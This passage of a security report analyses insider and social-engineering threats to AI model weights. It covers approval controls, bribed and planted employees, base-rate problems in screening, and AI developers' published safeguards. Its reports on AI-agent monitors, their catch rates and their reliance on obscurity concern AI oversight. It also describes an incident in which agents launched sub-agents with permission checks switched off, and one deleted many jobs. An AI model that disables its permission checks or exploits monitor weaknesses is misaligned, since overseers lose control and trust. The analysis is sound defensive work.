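A written rule that two people must approve an action depends on people following it, as Minot showed. Software can instead block the action until the second approval arrives. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system in the company's own data centres that checks that code and configurations meet minimum standards before they run, so that no employee acting alone can access user data without proper authorization. This applies whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of their account or received the permission by mistake.

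Google also routes some administrative commands through a proxy, an intermediate program that checks permissions and logs every request. The target machines accept commands only from the proxy, so an administrator can't avoid the approval step by connecting to them directly.

The same approach can protect account recovery, where many of the help-desk attacks succeeded. Google's *Protect sensitive admin actions with multi-party approvals* (2024) announced that customers of its office software could require a second administrator to approve changes to two-step verification and account recovery settings. An attacker who takes over one administrator's account would then need another administrator's approval to weaken everyone's login security.

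Barrett and colleagues give several recommendations that address the weaknesses described above:

- **Narrow requests.** An approver can judge "install this configuration file" far better than "give this engineer full control of the server". For weights, a request to run one named evaluation is easier to judge than a request to read the file.
- **A reason that software can check.** The requester cites a numbered ticket or customer case, and the system confirms that it exists and matches the data they want to see. This gives the approver information that doesn't come from the requester alone, although an attacker who can create tickets could still invent one.
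- **Temporary access.** The permission expires, so a wrong approval does harm for hours and not indefinitely. The company also gets a clear list of who had access at any time.
- **Protection for people who refuse.** An engineer may not feel able to reject a request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. The company can let approvers refer a decision to the security team afterwards, or have someone else audit a share of all approvals.

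Barrett and colleagues put the most weight on people's ability to refuse, and call a multi-party system "of little value" without it. Hofling's nurses obeyed an unknown doctor even though they had a rule to support a refusal.

Google's engineers also point out that two approvers can share a technical weakness. If both use the same kind of company computer, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other and approve the request from there, without deceiving anybody. Keeping two separate computers for each employee proved expensive and hard to sustain. Google instead has the requester confirm very risky actions on a specially secured phone, a method it calls three-factor authorization. This protects against widespread compromise of office computers but not against a dishonest requester, who would confirm the action. A second person's approval covers that case, so the two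 measures work best together.

The system also needs an emergency bypass, the "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts. Barrett and colleagues at Google advise giving it to a small team, allowing some uses only from guarded rooms, monitoring every use and testing the bypass regularly. Teams review their own emergency access each week, because a colleague can tell when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. A central group looks for patterns across teams that no single team would notice. If staff often need the bypass for the same task, the ordinary procedure probably needs fixing.

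These recommendations rest on engineering experience, and Barrett and colleagues give no figures for how often approvers refuse requests or catch attacks. A company with such a system could easily count its own refusals. An approver who has accepted thousands of requests without rejecting one is probably not reading them, since even honest engineers sometimes ask for more access than they need.

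## Insiders who are bribed, planted or acting for themselves

A bribed help-desk agent can skip a call-back or log one that never happened. Hardware keys don't stop insiders either, because insiders sign in with their own.

Tests that try to deceive gatekeepers can't identify those who are bribed, planted or acting for themselves. A dishonest gatekeeper has good reason to turn away testers who call under false pretences, and might have the best test record on the team.

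Researchers have tested honesty covertly, though with much smaller temptations. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to front-desk staff at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. Staff tried to contact the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those that held about $13. The money seems to have made people more honest, but we can't infer from this what a receptionist would do for a year's salary.

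### Bribed and coerced staff

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records. The agents passed on names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords. The criminals wanted these details for pretexting, in which they would pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their money. Coinbase counted 69,461 affected customers, refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

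Coinbase had caught some of the agents through its monitoring in earlier months and dismissed them. It recognised the incidents as one campaign only after the ransom demand arrived.

Foreign governments also recruit insiders. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* announced charges over employees allegedly giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. The users included dissidents, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo, who had received payments from a Saudi official.

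Some recruiters advertise for insiders. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that a member of Lapsus$ had offered phone-company employees up to $20,000 a week. In 2025 a ransomware gang offered the BBC journalist Joe Tidy a share of the ransom for access to his work laptop. When he stalled, the gang bombarded his phone with login requests.

Making offers to many employees is risky for an attacker if staff report them. Suppose an attacker approaches 50 people, each of whom independently has a 2% chance of accepting and a 10% chance of reporting the offer. There is about a 64% chance that at least one accepts, but a more than 99% chance that at least one reports the offer. An attacker who spends a year befriending one promising employee gives the company far fewer chances to find out.

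Coerced insiders may be honest, like the two Northern Bank managers whose families were taken hostage. Giving employees a way to signal distress, or imposing a delay they can't shorten, could help. None of the known AI developer cases described below involves coercion.

### Workers planted under false identities

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who was actually a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The engineer had passed four video interviews, and also a background check, because the identity belonged to a real person. When the engineer's work laptop began loading malware, KnowBe4's security team isolated it within about 25 minutes. The company had given the engineer only limited access and reported no loss of data.

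Such workers often rely on accomplices in the United States, who receive the laptops and keep them running so that the workers can connect from abroad. In July 2025 a judge sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had placed North Koreans in jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

Most North Korean workers planted in remote jobs seem to be there to earn wages for their government, but some also take data. US prosecutors said in June 2025 that some had obtained export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment. An AI company that hires remotely should therefore worry about planted workers even if it thinks spies are unlikely to target it.

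### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for machine learning. He began copying confidential files in May 2022, according to prosecutors. The following month, the head of a Beijing technology company emailed him an offer of more than $14,000 a month, CBS News reports. The copying began before this first known offer, which suggests that Ding was acting at least partly for himself. In 2023 he started his own company and sought investors in Beijing.

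Ding also wanted official support. The US Department of Justice quoted his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure that matched the international level. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters, so the theft concerned compute more than model weights.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to 10, though the judge must consider sentencing guidelines.

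Google took more than a year to notice the copying. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance in December 2023, which made it look as if he was at work while he was in China. The colleague may have thought this was a harmless favour. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. The jury rejected that argument, but it is still a fair criticism of how widely Google shared the files.

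Other insiders act from conviction, as Edward Snowden did when he copied secret US intelligence files in 2013. An AI researcher who believes weights should be public might take them without being paid.

### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

In a more recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, but they have not yet proved their allegations.

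Alfozan is presumed innocent. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The complaint alleges that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired him and said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

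Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought tickets out of the country for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

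On 24 November, Judge Tse agreed to release the former OpenAI engineer on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors were due to ask a judge on 3 December to return Alfozan to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

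The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for, so even if the allegations are true, nobody can yet say whether he was bribed, planted or acting for himself. The case does show that evidence may only become useful later. The room had no camera when the recorder was installed. OpenAI already had footage from outside the room, but nobody apparently saw a problem in it until someone found the recorder.

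### What collections of cases can measure

Any one company has too few insider cases for useful statistics, so researchers collect them from many organisations. The best-known collection belongs to CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues from CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. In 92% of cases, the sabotage followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion, and 80% of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried others. Fewer than half still had authorized access at the time of the attack, so some of the harm came through accounts or back doors that the employer had failed to close.

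Fraud develops differently. A later CERT study of 80 cases, most of them insider frauds at financial firms, found that employees had worked at the firm for more than five years on average before they began committing fraud, and that the victims then took an average of 32 months to notice.

US espionage studies suggest that only some insiders are recruited. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people. Of those who began spying after 1990, about two-thirds had volunteered and 80% received no payment. Money may still have mattered to those who weren't paid, since some offered secrets to undercover FBI agents and were arrested before any money changed hands.

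These studies describe insiders who were caught. Suppose that 50 of 100 insiders are careless and have an 80% chance of being caught, while the other 50 are careful and have a 10% chance. Investigators would catch 40 careless insiders and five careful ones. A researcher who studied only those 45 would conclude that 89% of insiders are careless, when the true share is 50%. Similarly, volunteers who walk into a foreign embassy may be easier to catch than people whom a skilled intelligence officer recruits quietly.

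The case collections also lack a comparison with honest staff. An employer who knows that 80% of saboteurs behaved worryingly still doesn't know how many other employees behaved the same way and did no harm. Employers can use the collections to learn what has happened and identify possible weaknesses to fix, but not to estimate the probability that a particular employee will turn against them.

Bunn and Sagan drew on cases from nuclear plants, armies and other secure sites, and did not calculate rates. One of their main lessons is that organisations often see warning signs and fail to act on them. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues had heard his extreme statements and the FBI had seen his messages to a radical preacher, but nobody put the information together. Bunn and Sagan also warn employers against assuming that serious insider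 problems can happen only elsewhere, an easy assumption for a young company whose staff share a mission.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

If warning signs are common among honest people, looking harder for them may mainly produce false accusations. The US National Research Council illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, using a polygraph more accurate than any then available.

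| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict enough to protect most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

Let *p* be the share of employees who are spies, *s* the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* the share of innocent people who fail it. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

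***sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))**

At the sensitive setting, *p* is 0.1%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 16%, so the chance that someone who fails the test is a spy is 0.5%, or about one in 200. At the strict setting the chance rises to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

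A second test would be of limited help, because most of the people who failed it would still be innocent. If all 1,606 people who failed at the sensitive setting took another test with the same error rates and independent results, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail again. An honest person who failed because they were nervous would probably be nervous the second time too, so the real number of innocent people failing twice would be higher.

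The same arithmetic applies to any method of flagging employees, including software that looks for unusual file access. If a method catches eight of the ten spies, it can wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,250 if half of the people it flags are to be spies. A weak signal can justify a quick, private look at a log, but not a suspension, because suspending everyone flagged would hurt about 200 honest people for every spy.

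### Vetting

A records check confirms that an identity exists and has no criminal history. Meeting a new employee in person and checking their documents is a better test of whether they are the person in those records. This would probably have exposed the North Korean worker in the KnowBe4 case, though there are no published trials of its effect.

Vetting is weaker against people who change after they are hired. If the average fraudster in CERT's study started more than five years after being hired, the original background check would have revealed little. Repeating checks every few years may reveal new debts or undisclosed foreign contacts, but most people with debts or relatives abroad never betray their employer.

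Vetting does the most harm when it turns into suspicion of a nationality. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after complaints of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought of leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and a company's vetting isn't a federal prosecution. But many AI researchers were born abroad, and if a company treats them as suspects, they may leave or become less willing to report anyone who tries to recruit them to spy.

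### Monitoring

There is better evidence that monitoring can change behaviour. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 US restaurants as their owners introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. But the study covered small, repeated thefts, and monitoring may not deter someone who plans to steal once and leave the country.

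Monitoring can also backfire. In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues, 2023), people who were told they were under surveillance cheated more than those who were not, and felt less responsible for their own conduct. A meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring by Ravid and colleagues (2022), covering more than 23,000 people, found no improvement in performance and slightly more stress. It studied productivity, not security, so it is better evidence of the harm to staff than of how many thieves monitoring catches.

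Logs of file transfers also miss anything an insider copies by hand. The US Department of Justice has charged Silicon Valley engineers who allegedly photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information from Google and another company over several months, a method that needs no technical skill.

Photographing a screen wouldn't work for stealing weights. If a screen shows 5,000 characters of ordinary text encoding 2,500 bytes, copying one terabyte would take 400 million photographs, or nearly 13 years at one a second. Monitoring large transfers therefore protects weights much better than it protects a training method that fits on a few pages. It also intrudes less, because a company can watch the few places where weights are stored without reading everyone's messages.

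### Less standing access

Standing access is permission that someone holds even when they don't need it. Removing it protects against every kind of insider, because a bribed or coerced employee can't misuse a permission they don't have. In Sella Nevo's example, 50 people who are each 98% trustworthy leave a 64% chance of a leak. If only ten can read the weights, the chance falls to 18%, and with five it is about 10%.

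That calculation assumes that the people who remain are as trustworthy as those removed and that an attacker doesn't concentrate on them. A smaller group is easier to threaten and to bribe one by one. The measure therefore works best with temporary permissions and a second approver, although Schickora's experiment showed that two officials can be more corrupt than one.

Coinbase's support agents needed to see some customer records to do their jobs, but few jobs require opening thousands. A support system could let agents see a customer's record only while that customer has an open request. This would limit the damage from a bribed agent without anyone needing to identify the agent first, so the base-rate problem wouldn't arise.

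No controlled trial has measured how many insider thefts such limits prevent, so the evidence comes mostly from arithmetic and past failures. The main drawback is slower work. Limits that apply to everyone, including executives, don't single anyone out, and they can protect an honest employee from suspicion after a leak. Some people must still have wide access, and Anthropic's published safeguards exclude some of them, as the next section describes.

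### Channels for raising concerns

Colleagues notice things that logs don't record, such as sudden wealth, a grievance or a strange request to scan a badge. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 frauds and found that tips had exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied roughly half of the tips. These figures exclude frauds that nobody discovered.

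Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed reports from the internal hotlines of US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Staff at well-run companies may be more willing to report, so the hotlines may not explain all of the difference.

Such a channel needs to accept complaints about the company as well as about colleagues. An engineer has a stronger motive to break the rules if they believe a model is dangerous and managers ignore them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for protected ways to raise safety concerns. A year later, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for some of these concerns. Such channels plausibly prevent some unauthorized leaks, but nobody has measured this.

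A programme to catch insiders can also discourage legitimate dissent if a company uses it to find critics. Telling a regulator about a hidden risk doesn't require taking the weights, so investigators can treat the two differently. A rule could let them search access logs for copied weights but not for contact with journalists or regulators, and someone outside management could check that they follow it. Without that protection, employees may stop reporting suspicious colleagues for fear of drawing attention to themselves.

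## What AI developers have in place, and how far the evidence applies to them

AI developers have published much more about the rules that protect their weights than about how reliably staff follow them. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts, including which attackers it doesn't expect to stop.

### Anthropic's controls on access

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls.

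At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic doesn't say whether the requester chooses the approver. If so, an attacker could ask one colleague after another until someone approves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on weights. Seven of them limit what follows from a gatekeeper's mistake.

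| Control | Rule | Effect after someone has been fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | One hijacked account isn't enough |
| Hardware keys | Staff log in with keys tied to the genuine site | Staff have no code to give a caller |
| Approved devices | Only company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights | A stolen password fails on the attacker's computer |
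| Approved software | Staff devices run only programs approved in advance | An unknown program doesn't start |
| Hourly login | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Stolen credentials are useful for less time |
| Approved networks | Sensitive operations fail from other network locations | A stolen session fails on the attacker's own network |
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |

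The software rule would have blocked the attack that Twente's callers imitated, because the unknown program would not have started.

Anthropic doesn't publish its limit on the rate of outgoing data. At a hypothetical ten megabits per second, an intruder would need about 18 days to copy two terabytes and would have to stay unnoticed throughout. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low rates over time.

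Some changes to the code that handles weights and security need extra reviews, and Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine ones. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but a change that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others too.

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range its standard called for. The company also hires outside penetration testers and red teams to simulate attacks. It doesn't report the results of these tests or say whether the testers try to deceive staff with false stories. That detail matters because a penetration test can be purely technical, such as a search for unpatched servers, and never involve a gatekeeper.

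### Attackers outside the commitment

ASL-3 is meant to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The label depends on a person's permissions, not their skill, so an unskilled engineer who takes a bribe counts as sophisticated if they can request that access. Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences as a whole would stop sophisticated insiders, though two-party approval is still an obstacle to them. This exclusion covers most of the employees whom a thief would want to bribe.

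Deception is different because a criminal who fools an honest approver is an outside attacker, so the commitment applies. It doesn't apply if a foreign state targets the company and fools the same approver with the same story, and the approver can't tell which kind of attacker is asking.

In 2025 Anthropic left out the strongest attackers partly because, it said, the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason has weakened as models have improved. By August 2026 the company described its Mythos model as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Its other reason, given in February 2026, was that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made.

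### Changes during 2026

In the February report, Anthropic also dropped the detailed lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy, having found the lists too rigid. ASL-3 now commits the company to a goal rather than specific controls. The security team can therefore replace a weak control quickly, but outsiders have fewer specific promises to check.

In an April update, Anthropic repeated the ten controls and exclusions. It had also begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing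 clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It did not say how many accounts remained.

The next full risk report came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the report's appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted. The public version doesn't identify the six, but two-party approval is probably among them, because it was the only control on the February list with a redacted note.

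According to the summary, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. It also said that weights will get harder to protect because new compute comes from providers whose security varies, models are improving faster than defences, and stricter controls on ordinary use make stealing the weights more attractive.

The August report also described a failure involving compute. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused that agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. The employee's access had passed to several agents without another human decision. This involved no deception, and requiring a second approver for weights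 would not have prevented it.

Anthropic has since shown that it will delay a product for security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

### Contractors and cloud staff

Many people who affect access to a model work for companies other than its developer. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not reach its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned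 about it through an outside tip.

Cloud providers' staff are closer to the weights. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies operate machines that run the models. Anthropic's critics and defenders have publicly disagreed about whether its commitments cover the people who operate these machines.

The critics start from Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage. The big cloud companies build rival models, and some of their staff and executives could get access to the machines. Anthropic's 2025 standard uses the term "internal employees" when discussing insiders and covers third-party environments separately. If that makes cloud staff suppliers rather than insiders, then a cloud executive who ordered a theft would be a corporate spy, and Anthropic would have promised to stop them. The critics doubt that it can.

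The policy's defenders point out that its definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process weights and doesn't mention the person's employer. Data-centre staff with that access therefore count as sophisticated insiders, whom the commitment excludes. Critics reply that this leaves out hundreds of people with the opportunity and a motive, and that an ordinary reader would never guess it from the policy. The two sides also disagree about what access means, since being able to reach a machine is different from having permission to read the weights on it.

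Apart from the definition, which supports the defenders, the document supports the critics. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access to deployed models, so it evidently regards cloud staff as a risk and relies partly on their employers to manage it. Anthropic could settle whether the commitment covers these staff by adding one sentence to the policy. Finding out how well a cloud provider's support desk resists a false request would require a test that the provider agrees to.

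### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published rules mainly cover who decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds commitments tied to legal requirements. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company's general description of its security measures, which include access controls, limits on outgoing data and insider-risk programmes.

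In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also rearranged its networks so that controlling one computing job isn't enough for an attacker to reach the internet or internal networks, according to SecurityWeek. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI added that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

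OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models. They would also hinder a person who had talked their way into a training job, but they do much less to stop someone already in the building, such as whoever hid the recorder in OpenAI's meeting room.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its recommendations for protecting models on RAND's security levels, and recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. Google has also published detailed engineering advice on requiring second approvals and using hardware keys. That advice comes from running its whole business, so it is better evidence of what Google can do than of how it guards a particular model's weights.

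### RAND's levels and the European code

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. RAND's third class of attacker includes lone insiders as well as criminal groups, so a system at SL3 should stop most lone insiders. ASL-3 does not require this for insiders who can request the weights.

Anthropic's two-party approval resembles the second approvals that RAND requires at SL3 and above. RAND also limits the number of people with access at those levels, but Anthropic hasn't published its number, so outsiders can't judge whether it meets that limit.

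Research techniques need different protection, because limits on outgoing data work only for large files. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five "insight security levels" based on compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would need government help and years of preparation.

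RAND leaves each company to decide which techniques deserve such treatment. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues will make slower progress, including on safety, so few techniques are likely to justify the top levels.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it state which attackers they intend to withstand, and must include insiders. The code also calls for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and for testing of the defences.

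This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders, because the code leaves room for judgement about how strong the protection should be, and Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law requires more than its risk reports cover. The code doesn't set a maximum failure rate for staff, so a company could follow it closely and still not know how often its help desk would give an impostor access.

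### An inference from four premises

Anthropic's 2025 report and the weight-security sections of its February and April 2026 reports contain no failure rate from pretext tests of the company's staff. If any other leading AI developer has published such a rate, it isn't well known. Companies may be keeping such figures private.

The case for expecting gatekeepers at AI companies to fail, and for trusting particular remedies, therefore rests on evidence from elsewhere. It needs four premises:

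1. Staff at AI companies resemble the people whom researchers and auditors have tested.
2. The attackers are at least as able as the testers.
3. The decisions are alike.
4. A safeguard that helped in a test still helps after attackers adapt to it.

Premises 1 to 3 concern how often gatekeepers fail. Premise 4 is needed only for the remedies.

### Are AI companies' staff like the people tested?

AI engineers know more about computers than most tax officials do, and their employers warn them that they are targets. They may also know the colleague whose name an impostor uses. These are good reasons to expect fewer failures.

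Allowing for chance, the tax agency's failure rate could have been as low as 26% in its best test. If an AI company's staff were ten times less likely to comply, at 2.6%, the chance that at least one of 20 would comply is still about 41%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require staff about 100 times less likely to comply than the tax officials.

Technical knowledge may provide part of that improvement, as Cloudflare's failure rate of at most about 4% suggests. But the results from Twente's researchers show that education alone doesn't guarantee it. AI companies have also hired quickly, and in the year-long European phishing study, new employees accounted for far more than their share of failures.

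Some direct evidence also comes from Anthropic's own staff. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, usually has to ask its user before it runs a command the user hasn't approved in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It suspected that users had grown careless because almost every command they saw was harmless. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. Later that year, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

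None of these employees was dealing with a stranger who wanted the weights, and they might be much more careful with one. But the research on rare targets would predict their carelessness, and working at an AI company did not prevent it.

The comparison with engineers also leaves out many gatekeepers. A help-desk agent, guard or cloud support worker may be a contractor who does the same job for an AI company as for a bank, so the first premise needs little defence in their case.

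### Testers with advantages that attackers lack

Testers have the employer's permission, so they don't risk arrest and may know how the organisation works. Companies also usually let simulated phishing emails through the filters that would stop many real ones. If 12% of people who receive a simulated email click, but filters would stop nine in ten real ones, only about 1.2% of the emails sent in a real campaign would lead to a click.

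The filter makes less difference than that suggests against an attacker who can easily send ten times as many messages. Real attackers can also be more persistent than the testers were and can threaten people, which no ethical tester would do.

The premise is doubtful for the average attacker, who is probably less skilled than a professional tester. It is safest for states and well-funded criminals that deliberately target an AI company. Anthropic's commitment doesn't cover states, so the evidence applies best to some of the attackers the company doesn't claim to stop.

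### Which decisions have close parallels

The rate at which employees give passwords to callers can't simply be applied to requests for model weights at Anthropic. An employee who gives a caller a password makes one quick decision alone, while a request for weights goes through a slower process that requires a hardware key, a written reason and a second person.

In the AI company's system, a person still makes the final judgment about whether a reason is genuine, and other people can replace the key or reset the account. How well the evidence from penetration tests applies depends on the gatekeeper.

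| Gatekeeper at an AI company | Closest published evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk agent | Covert calls to phone companies' support staff | The callers posed as customers, not colleagues |
| Employee whose account can reach weights | Calls to tax officials and Twente researchers | Keys and device rules may block the harm |
| Second approver | Double-checking of drugs in hospitals | Nobody designs a wrong dose to look right |
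| Cloud support worker | Covert calls to phone companies' support staff | A large business customer may have named contacts |
| Data-centre guard | Covert tests of searches at federal buildings | Searching a bag is different from judging a story |

The evidence applies most directly to help desks. Even at the phone companies with strong checks, agents often ignored them. An AI company that has never tested its help desk has little reason to assume it would do much better.

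The evidence is much weaker for second approvers. Evidence from hospitals shows that a second check can become a formality, but the percentages found there can't be applied to requests to use model weights. There are hardly any relevant measurements of how guards respond to a visitor with a false story.

### After the attackers adapt

Nearly every measured benefit dates from before attackers adjusted to the safeguard. After companies adopted hardware keys, attackers began using stolen sessions and persuading staff to enrol new passkeys. If attackers can always switch easily to another method, a safeguard that stopped every attack in a test may hardly reduce the number of successful intrusions.

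The strength of this objection depends on how the safeguard works. Training staff to spot suspicious wording loses its value once attackers write better messages. But a security key won't work at a false address even if the attacker knows exactly how keys operate, and a bribed employee can't misuse a permission that the company has removed. The attacker then has to find a method that the remaining defences don't cover, which takes time and may expose them.

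Safeguards that depend on secrecy are also fragile. In its April update, Anthropic acknowledged that its systems for monitoring its own AI agents "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". They would work less well against an attacker who knew how they operated, so a test by someone without that knowledge would overstate the protection.

The fourth premise therefore holds for some safeguards and fails for others. An AI company can test whether it holds for a given safeguard by telling the red team how the safeguard works and letting the team change tactics between attempts. If the failure rate stays low, the safeguard's benefit probably doesn't depend on surprise.

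### Figures a developer could publish

Publishing a failure rate gives attackers little help, because they already assume that some staff will comply, and they can't learn from a percentage whom to call or what to say. The US tax auditors published their results three times and named the agency.

Anthropic also publishes comparable figures about its AI monitors. In February 2026 it reported that one monitor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks by an AI agent. In April it reported that a later stage of the system had alerted researchers to four of five planted attacks. Similar figures about people would be no more useful to an attacker than these, provided the company left out the cover stories that worked, the names of teams and sites, and any weakness it had not yet fixed.

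A developer could publish these figures once a year:

- **Help-desk tests.** The number of covert requests, the share that agents granted, and the share of calls in which they completed every identity check.
- **Second approvals.** How many genuine requests for weights approvers refused, and how many planted false ones they accepted.
- **Reporting.** The share of tested staff who raised the alarm, and the median time until the first report.
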